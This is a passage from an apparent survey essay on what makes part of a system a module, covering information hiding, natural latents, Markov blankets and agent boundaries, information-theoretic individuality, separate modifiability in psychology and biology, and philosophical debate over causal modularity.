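The number of bits needed also depends on which parts can send messages. Suppose the first part stores eight bits and the second must find the bit at position y. There are 256 possible contents, each with a different row, so a one-way message from the first part needs 8 bits. If the second part can first send the position, which takes 3 bits, the reply is a single bit, and the total is 4. Parnas's CHAR function works the same way. The caller supplies three numbers and gets one character back, however long the stored text is.

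But the finished keyword index depends on the whole text, so over a complete run the line-storage module must still pass on at least as much information as the text contains. Low total traffic therefore can't be what makes it a good module. To capture Parnas's idea, let x be the module's design and y the code for the rest of the program, and let f record whether the two work together. Suppose there are four ways to pack the characters. In the flowchart division, the other modules work only if they match the format, so the four designs have four different rows and the interface contains 2 bits about the decision. In Parnas's division, CHAR returns the same characters in every format, so all four rows are the same and the interface contains log₂ 1 = 0 bits about the decision. A hidden decision is then one that contributes nothing to the message, and the calculation needs a set of alternative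 designs to compare.

A short message also relies on a convention that both sides share. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, an essay on how people might understand the insides of AI systems, gives the example of a customer who orders statues by number. Ordering "1" works only if everyone numbers the statues, and the packages of material for making them, the same way. If there are too many possible statues to list, the message might instead specify the number of figures, their heights and their expressions. Such a message has parts, which someone studying the system could try to learn one at a time.

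### What two parts have in common

The table tells us how long a message must be, but people would also like to know what it is about. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them, as temperature explains the readings of several thermometers. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study latents that satisfy two conditions with respect to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂:

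- *Mediation.* Once we know the latent Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other. In other words, Λ screens them off from each other.
- *Redundancy.* We can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Their standard example is a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of it is enough to estimate the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the molecules in one chunk tell us almost nothing about those in a distant one. (A Markov blanket, which some researchers use to define the boundary of an agent, also screens off one part from another.)

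Let s, a and b be independent fair bits, and let X₁ consist of s and a, and X₂ of s and b. Then s is a natural latent because it screens the two parts off from each other and we can recover it from either one. The pair (s, a) also screens them off, but we can't recover a from X₂. We can recover a constant from either part, but it doesn't screen them off, because they share s.

Two parts have an exact natural latent only if some quantity is certain to come out the same when calculated from either part, and the parts are independent once we know that quantity. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy that is wrong one time in ten. Every combination of values can occur, so only a constant is certain to come out the same. Knowing a constant leaves the parts dependent, so they have no exact natural latent.

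For cases like this, Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short of each condition. For two parts, the mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when we know only one part, taking whichever part leaves more. In the noisy example, choosing X₁ itself as the latent leaves only a redundancy error, of 0.47 bits, and choosing a constant leaves only a mediation error, of 0.53 bits.

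Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent screens X₁ and X₂ off from each other. They prove that Alice can be sure Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

For the "if" part, suppose Λ is Alice's natural latent. Each part of the world determines Λ, so Λ is something the parts have in common. Bob's latent screens the parts off from each other, so it must contain everything they have in common, and therefore determines Λ. For the "only if" part, Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since any variable screens itself off from everything else. So Alice's latent must be recoverable from X₁ and from X₂ separately, which is the redundancy condition.

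With errors, the guarantee becomes

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where the left side is the number of bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent for somebody who knows Bob's. The mediation error is that of Bob's latent and the redundancy error that of Alice's. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, because the majorities usually differ only when the bias is close to one half. The bias screens the two batches off exactly. The theorem therefore says that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

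In the noisy example, the bound is 0.94 bits for a latent that has only one bit, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The formula allows for errors in the two conditions but still assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions.

An earlier form of the theorem, which Wentworth describes in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), required both agents to use natural latents. The 2025 form requires this only of Alice. It also drops "stochastic" natural latents, a looser kind that had made a confusing caveat necessary for every result, according to the post that introduced *Natural Latents*. Neither part has to determine a stochastic latent, but once we know one part, the other must add no information about the latent. One reader gave the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs up at the same temperatures that give someone goose pimples. Once we have seen the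 mirror, we learn nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but we still don't know it exactly. We can tell from either the mirror or the skin whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror, and that fact is an ordinary natural latent.

A 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, offered a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, an ordinary one exists with a comparable error. One step was invalid and its writers could not repair it, but they announced a new proof in August 2026. The theorem about Alice and Bob does not depend on this result.

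By the theorem, if two parts have a natural latent, any variable that accounts for all the dependence between them must contain it. In the example with s, a and b, a complete record of the interface must therefore include s. But the theorem is about shared information, which parts can have without passing messages. In the 2022 team's duck example, two unconnected tracks in a network both detect the same duck, so the presence of the duck can be a natural latent between them.

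The theorem also takes the division into X₁ and X₂ as given. In the earlier system of four bits, b copies a and d copies c. If we separate the two pairs, a constant is a natural latent. If we separate a from the other three, the natural latent is a, and if we group a with c and b with d, it is the pair (a, c). All seven ways of dividing the system in two have an exact natural latent, so we can't identify the modules by checking whether one exists. Choosing the division with the smallest latent correctly separates the pairs here, but it is again a search for the least shared information, with the same bias towards tiny groups.

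Natural latents can also connect a system's state at one time with its state at a later time. Wentworth and Lorell expect them where part of the state persists while the rest is scrambled, as in Simon's building. For the walker in the original four cubicles, the starting room screens off the starting cubicle from the later one. After one step, the later cubicle leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the starting room. After 34 steps it leaves 0.81 bits, so the room is no longer a good natural latent between the two times.

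### Rebuilding the whole from its parts

Engineers often want to predict what a system will do without looking inside its parts. Under a compositional definition, parts are modules if their behaviour at the interface determines the behaviour of the whole.

Whether we can work out what the whole does from summaries of its parts depends on what the summaries record. Suppose one box contains a wire that joins terminals a and b, and another contains a wire that joins b and c. If we record only whether each box connects a to c, we record "no" for both, even though together they connect a to c. If we remove the second wire, we still record "no" for both, but the whole no longer connects a to c. These summaries therefore leave out information we need to work out whether the whole connects a to c.

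A better summary records which of the three terminals each box joins together. There are five possibilities, so 3 bits are enough however many wires the box contains, and combining the two summaries always gives the right connections. But we can't use them to work out how much current will flow, because that depends on the resistance of the wires. A part can therefore have a small interface for one question and a large one for another. If we allowed summaries of any length, every part would qualify as a module, since a complete description of each part and its connections determines the whole.

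Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, give a compositional definition for models of computer systems. Each component has a current behaviour, a list of other components that influence it, and a rule that determines its next behaviour. To divide such a system, one chooses two groups that together include every component and may overlap. The overlap is the interface if

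- every component outside the overlap is influenced only by components of its own group, and
- every component in the overlap is influenced only by others in the overlap.

Each group then has its own smaller model, and the changes in the full system can be recovered from the changes in the two models, which have to agree on the interface.

One of their examples has three components. The first cycles through three states. The second switches permanently from "off" to "on" if it is updated while the first is in its second state. The third never changes. We can put the first and second components in one group and the first and third in another, so that the groups share the first component as their interface. If the second component is still off when an engineer replaces the first component's rule so that it stays in its first state, the second will never switch on. The division remains valid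 because the new rule doesn't change which components influence which. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this holds for every intervention of the kind they allow. This is an advantage over a natural latent, which an intervention can destroy by changing the probabilities.

However, these conditions exclude many ordinary modules. Components in the overlap can't respond to anything outside it, so the private components of one group can never influence those of the other. Parnas's modules break this rule whenever one calls another, because the request depends on the caller's own state. The conditions also allow a trivial division in which one group contains everything and the other is empty. The definition guarantees that the divisions it allows are safe, but it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

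### Small messages and wide channels

A small message can have large effects. In the parity example, the message is a single bit, but raising x by one reverses the answer for every y. In the comparison example, the message has 3 bits, and raising x by one changes the answer for only one of the seven values of y. The part with the smaller interface has more influence over the result. This matters a great deal to someone who wants modules to contain faults, as Simon did, but not to an engineer who wants to replace that part, because the new one only has to get one bit right. Parnas's packing format is a similar case, since choosing among four formats takes only 2 bits, but changing the format means rewriting every module in the flowchart division.

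The opposite case is a wide channel that carries little useful information. Suppose the part with x sends all three bits and the receiving part calculates their parity. The shortest sufficient message is still 1 bit, because the formula depends on the function and not on the wires. But an engineer who replaces the sender has to reproduce all three signals, or at least know that only their parity matters. Moving the parity calculation to the sender's side would reduce the interface to one wire. The length of the shortest message is therefore the minimum size of the interface, and the actual size depends on where we draw the boundary.

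Parnas found an unnecessarily wide interface in his own design and called it a design error. The interface of his circular shifter guaranteed a particular order for the shifts, although the other modules could have worked without this guarantee. It ruled out a version that produced the shifts in alphabetical order from the start, which would have left the alphabetiser with nothing to do. A measure of the information that the other modules use might miss the error, because the guarantee restricts future designs even if no module relies on it.

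Interfaces can also be too small. LessWrong's introduction to a book of essays on modularity warns that parts with simple boundaries can't share everything they contain, which can lead to coordination failures. If the part with x in the comparison example could send only one bit, it might report whether x is at least 4. When all values are equally likely, the best guesses based on that report are wrong one time in seven.

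## Is the boundary of an agent the boundary of a module?

A cell's membrane and an animal's skin and sense organs are interfaces. Several researchers have tried to define living things and agents (systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them) by the interface around them. If they are right, an agent is a module of the world, and a method that finds modules should also find agents.

### Markov blankets

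The usual starting point is the *Markov blanket*, which Judea Pearl introduced for diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The Markov blanket of a node is the smallest set of other nodes whose values, once known, leave the remaining nodes with no further information about it. It consists of the node's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

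For example, suppose the temperature of a room controls a thermostat's switch. The switch and the power supply together determine whether a heater is on, and the heater drives an electricity meter. The blanket of the switch consists of the temperature, the heater and the power supply. Once we know these three, reading the meter gives us no more information about the switch. The power supply belongs in the blanket because the heater could be off because the switch is off or because the power has failed.

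The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced Markov blankets to biology. According to his free energy principle, self-organising systems persist by minimising "free energy", roughly the mismatch between what they sense and what their internal model predicts. A system's blanket consists of its sensory and active states, which separate its internal states from external ones. In 2013, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that interacted through short-range forces and gathered into a blob. Aiming to show that blankets form spontaneously, he looked for them in a table of which particles influenced which at the end of the run.

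Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which help a scientist reason with a diagram, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries of organisms. The mathematics supports only the first kind. Using blankets to settle where a mind or an organism ends requires additional philosophical premises, and the answer then depends mostly on those premises.

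The thermostat illustrates their point. If another modeller includes the relay through which the switch turns on the heater, the switch's blanket shrinks to the temperature and the relay, although nothing in the room has changed. One published reply was that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary. That is reasonable for a scientist who says which model they are using, but accepting it means giving up the hope that the mathematics alone will show where an organism ends.

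Feedback causes another problem. The heater also warms the room, but the diagram left this out because it would have created a loop. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind blankets to networks that have no loops and no time. Suppose a cell's membrane takes a new random bit at every step, and the inside and outside of the cell both copy the membrane's bit from one step earlier. The inside and outside never influence each other, but they always agree, and the membrane's present bit doesn't explain their agreement. A physical barrier therefore need not be a Markov blanket at any given moment.

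### Measuring leaks

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defines a boundary by following influences from one step to the next. He divides the world into an interior V (the "viscera"), a passive boundary P, an active boundary A and an environment E. The system perceives through the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls, and acts through the active boundary, which the interior mostly controls. A living system must also make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

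Critch measures leakage in each direction by conditional mutual information:

infiltration = I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

exfiltration = I(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t)

Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what the system and its boundary already provide. Exfiltration is the information the interior provides about the outside world's next state beyond what the boundary and the environment already provide. We combine each measure over all times t, for example with an average or a maximum. Both are zero in the membrane example if we treat the membrane as the passive boundary.

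Suppose the environment takes a new random bit at each step, an eye copies it, and a brain copies the eye one step later. Infiltration is zero. If a fault makes the brain copy the environment directly one time in ten, infiltration rises to 0.05 bits per step. The brain still gets 0.71 bits per step from the eye, but this doesn't count as leakage. Unlike informational closure, Critch's definition allows a module to depend heavily on its surroundings.

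However, the formulas set no limit on the size of the boundary. If we count the entire environment as passive boundary and the entire interior as active boundary, nothing is left on either side to leak. A useful definition would also have to penalize larger boundaries.

Leakage also depends on which histories occur. In the earlier example, two cells start in opposite states and copy each other. If we treat one cell as the interior and the other as the environment, with no boundary between them, infiltration is zero, as transfer entropy was, even though the interior gets its next state entirely from the environment.

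It can also be hard to divide a boundary into active and passive features. One reader objected that both sides, or neither, may control some features. For example, both the body and the weather affect skin temperature. Critch suggested assigning each feature by its *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

The requirement about decisions should separate agents from other things with boundaries. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* notes that a rock has reasonably clear boundaries, but that it makes little sense to call it an agent. Critch represents decisions by a rule that takes the state of the interior and boundary and gives probabilities for the next interior and actions. The system survives as a decision-maker as long as some such rule continues to predict it well. But a rock seems to meet this formal condition too, because the rule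 "stay as you are" predicts it very well.

The rule is more useful for distinguishing a boundary crossing from a violation. When two paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, information and matter cross both boundaries. Critch does not consider this a violation if each paramecium opens its membrane according to its own decision rule.

### Agents that move

It is hard to draw a fixed boundary around an animal that moves. Abram Demski presents Sam Eisenstat's argument about this in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, and *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates it with a grasshopper. Suppose each node of the diagram is a small region of space at a particular time, and the grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it senses. The Markov blanket is a fixed set of nodes, chosen without knowing which way the grasshopper will hop. If it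 surrounds both landing places, it always contains some empty air. If it surrounds only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper, the grasshopper is outside it after the first hop.

To build a model with one node for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is, we must already have found the grasshopper, so we don't need a blanket to find it. Attaching the nodes to particles instead of places would help only briefly, because animals continually replace the matter they are made of.

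John Wentworth replied that the argument rules out only "structural" blankets, which are sets of nodes in a given diagram. A blanket can also consist of quantities calculated from the whole world's state, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski accepted that he had made an unnecessary assumption and stopped endorsing the post. Critch's variables are also functions of the world's state, so they too can follow a moving agent.

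The reply leaves two problems. Demski pointed out that if the quantities need not come from a causal diagram, it is unclear what makes some of them inputs and others outputs, a distinction that was part of the appeal for Critch. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version lacks a way to specify where the agent is. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's definition, suggests that an AI system might find blankets by inferring causes from data, but does not show how.

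In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) looks for agents in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a local rule. A later region counts as a continuation of an earlier one only if a short program can locate it, given the rule, the times, the earlier region's position and everything outside that earlier region. This excludes regions pieced together from whichever cells happen to hold the information. We must also be able to tell from the later region, to within a few bits, what we put in the earlier one, for at least three quarters of the contents we could have chosen.

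A program of this kind can track a grasshopper whose hops depend on its surroundings, because the program takes a description of the surroundings as input. But we must use the same later region for all the contents we try. If the direction of a hop depends on the grasshopper's own state, some contents send it left and others right, and Demski's difficulty arises again.

Doubrovinski's method solves a problem that arises for both moving and reproducing agents. No measure of contents can tell two exact copies apart, but changing one copy need not affect the other. He proves that, under a simple rule based on odd and even numbers, a square pattern splits into four separate individuals within as many steps as the square has cells along one side.

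### Individuals that carry information forward

The criteria biologists often use to identify individuals, membranes and reproduction, have exceptions. Most worker ants do not reproduce, and a virus can complete its life cycle only inside a host cell. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) wanted a method that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what life there looked like. *The information theory of individuality* defines an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. By this definition, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals.

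Let S be the present state of a candidate system, E the state of its environment, and S′ the system's next state. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, an earlier version of the paper, divide the information that predicts S′ in two ways:

I(S,E ; S′) = I(S;S′) + I(E;S′ | S)

I(S,E ; S′) = I(E;S′) + I(S;S′ | E)

The first line attributes everything the system's own state can predict to the system, and the rest to the environment. The second line starts with what the environment can predict and attributes only the remainder to the system. Krakauer and colleagues call I(S;S′) and I(S;S′ | E) two measures of autonomy. The term I(E;S′ | S) measures how far the system is from informational closure.

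The table applies both divisions to a system and an environment with one fair bit each. The two bits are independent except in the last row.

| How the system gets its next state | I(S;S′) | I(E;S′ given S) | I(E;S′) | I(S;S′ given E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies the environment's bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes S XOR E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps its bit, which always equals the environment's | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

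The 2020 paper distinguishes organismal, colonial and driven individuals, which differ in how much they inherit from their own past and how much they depend on the environment. A system that keeps its own bit is a simple organismal case, and one that copies the environment is an extreme driven case. The last row is ambiguous because its numbers would be the same if the system copied the environment's bit instead of keeping its own.

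The earlier version also proposes the difference between the two autonomies, I(S;S′) − I(S;S′ | E), as a score for communities that should be high when system and environment act jointly. But the score is −1 bit in the XOR case, where only the two together determine the outcome, so it has the wrong sign for joint effects. It is highest, at +1 bit, in the last row, where the environment only duplicates what the system already contains.

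Finding individuals requires trying different boundaries. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is over a million for 20 variables. Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a small system and adding variables until doing so no longer makes its future easier to predict. But adding variables never lowers either measure of autonomy. Two unrelated coins that nobody ever turns over have one bit of autonomy each and two bits together, so choosing the boundary with the highest raw score would treat them as one individual.

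Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, corrected for this by normalising the score by group size. They tested it in a simulation in which species mutate and each species' success depends on which others are present. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, and groups of five or six usually scored highest. At mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above about 0.05 no stable populations formed. Because no groups were programmed into the simulation, the result suggests that they can arise from mutation and reproduction alone, but there were also no known groups to check the score against.

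Krakauer and colleagues distinguish individuals from modules. They say researchers usually identify modules in static systems, whereas an individual also needs a history and some means of preserving itself. By this standard, a module need not be an individual. However, the methods described earlier for following disturbances over time show that modules need not be static.

### Disturbances that return, and loops that close

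In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) use interventions to measure what an agent exchanges with its environment. They simulate a row of cells, mark off one stretch as the agent, flip a single cell and compare the result with an undisturbed run. They record how much a flip inside the agent changes the environment, how much a flip outside changes the agent, and how much of the effect of a flip inside the agent remains there late in the run.

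The last measurement can mislead because a disturbance may leave the agent and come back through the environment, making the agent seem to have retained it. LuValle and colleagues therefore reset every environment cell to its undisturbed value at each step. This would distinguish the two copying cells from cells that reverse their own states. If we flip one copying cell, the change passes to its neighbour and would return a step later, but resetting the neighbour removes it, whereas a change to a self-reversing cell remains. Anyone who measures a module while it is connected to the rest of a system needs a similar precaution.

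The researchers choose the boundary in these experiments, so the scores cannot be used to find it. A high score also does not imply a well-functioning agent, since a part that repairs damage would erase the flip and score low on retention. LuValle and colleagues prove that a simple controller must transmit some information if it faces unpredictable challenges that require different responses and have no other route to its output. But they also construct controllers that have identical information scores, though some succeed and others fail. For example, a thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats a hot room, transmits as much information as a correctly wired one.

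Other definitions of a living system's boundary rely on *organisational closure*, in which a system's processes produce the conditions for one another. For example, a cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes help make the membrane. In *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that loops of cause and effect are not enough to define a boundary, partly because a steady loop has no identifiable first cause. They add a second relation, *constitution*, between a mechanism and the variables that make it up.

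Their simplest system has an input a and a mechanism F that turns a into a response b. The response changes two variables, c₀ and c₁, which together make up F. For example, F could be an animal's rule for reacting to noise, where c₀ is the threshold for reacting, c₁ is the strength of the reaction, and each reaction changes both. This creates two loops, one through each variable. The system consists of everything in the loops, and a is an external cause.

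Ohmura and colleagues require at least two constituting variables because, with only one, any change in F would be a change in that variable, and they hold that F could not also cause that change. But they allow a single variable to be a list of numbers. If we write c₀ and c₁ as one list, the same system no longer qualifies, so the boundary seems to depend on notation.

The definition of organisational closure also places no limit on how strongly the outside world affects the system. The animal's response could depend almost entirely on the noise, and the loops would still close. Organisational closure therefore does not require the relative independence that makes something a module, though it may be a good way to identify systems that determine or maintain themselves.

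### Goals as a separate part

A textbook agent has a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and goals, which score those results. A planner searches for the action with the best score. The 2022 team wanted to know whether real agents are organised like this. People seem to keep what they want somewhat separate from what they believe, at least in abstract reasoning, so goals might often be modules. If they are not, the team hoped to train agents whose goals are modules, which would make the goals easier to control.

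We can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent's goals are separate from its beliefs. An agent that goes left may want an apple and expect to find one there, or it may want a pear and expect to find one there. A table that lists an action for every situation could produce the same behaviour without containing any goals. The claim that the goals are separate must therefore be about the agent's internal structure. Some part of the agent would have to determine the scores and stay the same while its beliefs change.

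Critch's distinctions also apply inside an agent. The part that contains the goals would receive predicted results through a passive boundary and send scores to the planner through an active one, with little leakage around either. This part would not have to make decisions or preserve itself, so it could be a module without being an agent.

Even a well-separated goal depends on the world model for its meaning. Suppose the world model describes each result by the number of apples and the number of pears, in that order, and the goal part scores a result by the first number. If researchers freeze the goal part while the world model keeps learning, and the world model comes to list pears first, the agent will start collecting pears. If the number of apples is a natural latent, a later world model may still contain it, but the researchers would have to find it and reconnect the goal part to it.

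## Is a module a part that can be changed or removed separately?

Some definitions count part of a system as a module if it can be changed without changing the other parts, however much information the parts exchange. A stereo's speakers and amplifier are modules in this sense because either can easily be replaced without altering the other. Researchers need this kind of separation to freeze an agent's goals while its beliefs keep changing.

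### Factors that alter one process at a time

The psychologist Saul Sternberg uses this test to divide up mental processes. *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) defines two parts of a process, A and B, as modules if and only if each can be changed without changing the other. To show this, an experimenter looks for two *factors*, usually experimental manipulations, one that changes A but not B and one that changes B but not A.

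One of his examples is an experiment by Seth Roberts, who trained rats to press a lever for food that became available a fixed time after a signal. On trials without food, the rats pressed faster and faster until about the time food usually came, then slowed. Moving the food from 20 to 40 seconds after the signal delayed this peak by 20 seconds but hardly changed the peak rate of pressing. Giving food on 80% of trials instead of 20% raised the peak rate by 42 presses a minute but shifted the time of the peak by only about a second. This is good evidence that one process measured the time and another set the rate.

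Roberts had a separate measure for each process. A reaction time is harder to interpret because it includes the time taken by every process. Suppose people take 400 ms on average to press a button after seeing a digit. Blurring the digit raises this to 450 ms, and requiring a more complicated response raises it to 430 ms. If people first recognise the digit and then prepare the response, the blur adds 50 ms to the first stage and the complicated response adds 30 ms to the second. Both changes together should give 480 ms. If the result is 510 ms instead, the interaction is 30 ms, because the blur adds 80 ms when the response is complicated and 50 ms when it is simple.

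The prediction of 480 ms depends on three assumptions:

- The stages don't overlap, and the response comes when both have finished, so their durations add up.
- Each factor affects the duration of only one stage.
- The factors make the same operations faster or slower, without adding or replacing any.

The durations need not be statistically independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

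*Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) describes a real experiment of this kind by Smulders and colleagues. Image quality changed reaction times by 34 ms, and requiring three keystrokes instead of one changed them by 25 ms. The interaction was only 2 ms, with a standard error of 5 ms. The researchers also recorded electrical activity over the part of the brain that controls the hands. This activity becomes lopsided when a person starts to prepare a response with one hand. Image quality changed the time before this moment by 34 ms and the time after it by 1 ms. The number of keystrokes changed the time before it by 4 ms and the time after it by 21 ms. The recordings support the same division into two stages.

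An interaction does not rule out modules. Suppose two processes run at the same time and take 400 and 390 ms, and the response has to wait for the slower one. One factor adds 50 ms to the first process and the other adds 40 ms to the second. The reaction times are again 400 ms with neither factor, 450 ms with the first and 430 ms with the second. With both factors, the reaction time is 450 ms instead of the 480 ms expected if the effects were additive, even though each factor affects only one process.

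Additive effects on a single combined measure do not prove that more than one module is involved either, as Henson points out in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011). If one factor slowed a single process by 50 ms and the other slowed it by 30 ms, the total would also be 480 ms. This is why the brain recordings matter. Sternberg also warns against concluding that a factor has no effect just because an experiment failed to detect one. The experiment must be precise enough to rule out an effect of any important size.

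Modules in Sternberg's sense do not always combine into larger modules. He imagines three processes, A, B and C, and three factors. One factor alters only A and B, another only B and C, and the third only A and C. For any two of the processes, one factor alters the first but not the second, and another alters the second but not the first. But if we treat A and B as one part, every factor that alters C also alters that part. The 2022 team wanted modules to be able to contain other modules, but in this case there is no evidence that A and B together form a module.

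### Genes and traits

In evolution, the changes are mutations. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued in 1996 that evolution can improve complex organisms more easily if each gene affects many traits within a functional group and few outside it. Biologists call this pattern *variational modularity*. In this made-up example, an x means that a gene affects a trait.

| Gene | Beak length | Beak depth | Leg length | Foot size |
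|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x | | |
| 2 | x | x | | |
| 3 | | | x | x |
| 4 | | x | x | x |

Eight of the nine effects fall within one of two groups, the beak traits and the leg traits. A mutation in gene 1 can change the beak without changing the leg. If each effect of a mutation is as likely to be harmful as helpful, independently of the others, a mutation that affects two traits harms neither one time in four, but one that affects all four traits avoids harm only one time in sixteen.

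Whether we can change parts separately depends on the kinds of change available. An anatomist would see an animal's left and right legs as separate parts, and a surgeon can operate on one without touching the other. But a mutation that lengthens one leg usually lengthens both, so for evolution the two legs are a single module.

Engineers who redesign cells care about a different kind of change: moving a part to a new setting. Wiley, Cintolesi and colleagues (2026), in *DigiPhen*, describe modules as parts whose functions are mostly independent of their context, so that one could predict what a cell will do from what its modules do. They add that "modular" still lacks a precise biochemical definition. Some studies propose defining biological modules by feedback and by insulation from what lies downstream. Researchers have not tested this much, mainly because feedback and insulation are hard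 to measure.

### Equations that can be replaced

A causal model can consist of equations, each of which calculates one variable from its direct causes. In the earlier thermostat diagram, suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that it is always on. A new equation, "heater = on", replaces the one that made the heater depend on the switch and the power supply. The other equations still hold, since the switch still responds to the temperature and the meter to the heater. Philosophers call a causal system modular if one can replace each equation without changing the others. Every intervention do(B=b) relies on this property, because it replaces the equation for B and keeps the rest.

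In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) used modularity to defend the causal Markov condition, a principle behind many methods of finding causes in data. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. They argued that anyone who thinks we can use causes to manipulate their effects is already committed to this condition.

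Their argument is roughly this. Suppose neither X nor Y causes the other, and we hold X's known direct causes fixed. Any remaining variation in X must come from influences that act on X alone, so it is equivalent to an intervention on X. By modularity, an intervention on X leaves Y's equation intact, so Y does not change. X and Y are therefore independent once we know X's direct causes.

The argument assumes that X has some influences of its own. In *Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail* (2001), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that every effect has a cause it does not share with other effects. In a toaster, a moving lever pushes the rack open and also breaks the circuit. Bolts hold the rack to the lever, so only the lever can move the rack while the toaster stays intact. She also imagines a bomb so well sealed that nobody can reach one component without disturbing all of them.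 If causation required separate causes, either nobody could build this bomb or the steps inside it would not be causes and effects.

One answer is that we can unbolt the rack. Cartwright replies that the bolts are not one of the causes at work inside the toaster, but the reason it works as it does. That seems right, but unbolting the rack still replaces the rack's equation and leaves the others alone. Cartwright distinguishes the claim that every effect has a cause of its own from the claim that there could be a similar system with only one law changed. She doubts both, but the toaster is evidence only against the first. The second claim usually matters more to someone looking for modules. For example, nobody can alter one component of the sealed bomb, but an engineer with the plans could build another bomb that differs only in that component.

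Cartwright argues that separate causes would not make experiments easier, because we need the same background knowledge whether or not we can vary one cause alone. Suppose turning a dial raises X by 2 and the outcome by 6. If the dial affects the outcome only through X, each unit of X adds 3. If the dial also adds 2 to the outcome by another route, each unit of X adds only (6 − 2)/2 = 2. We have to know the size of this side effect, whether it is 2 or 0, to interpret the experiment.

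Cartwright's best-known objection to the Markov condition uses the example of a chemical factory. A process there produces a useful chemical 80% of the time, and produces a pollutant whenever it produces the chemical. The two products are not independent even when we know that the process ran, because we can still infer the presence of the pollutant from that of the chemical. A defender might reply that a fuller description of the process would explain both products, but there may be nothing more to describe if the process is truly random.

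In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument, and they rebuilt it. Cartwright replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that the proof was still invalid. She added that its premise was only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain test, not that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. In *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006), Daniel Steel also found the argument invalid, partly because it defined modularity in terms of independence between pairs of variables. Looking only at pairs was also the weakness of mutual information in the secret key example. Steel thought that reformulating modularity could repair the argument, but doubted that the result would add much.

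These objections mainly concern the step from modularity to the Markov condition. They don't settle whether the mechanisms in a particular system can be changed separately. Even where they can, this kind of modularity doesn't show how to group the variables, because it applies to every equation. A neural network with a million units has a million replaceable equations.

### Descriptions with nothing in common

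A stricter idea is that two mechanisms are independent if knowing one is no help in describing the other. Janzing and Schölkopf made this precise in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008). They write each mechanism as a string of bits x and use its *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x. The information that two strings have in common is

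I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that produces both. Two mechanisms are *algorithmically independent* if this is zero, apart from a constant that does not depend on the strings.

Unlike ordinary mutual information, this formula applies to individual objects and needs no probabilities. If two people write down the same 1,000 random bits, the strings share about 1,000 bits of information, and we would suspect copying. If both write the first 1,000 binary digits of π, the strings share very little information in this sense because a short program generates those digits, and the two people could easily have chosen π independently.

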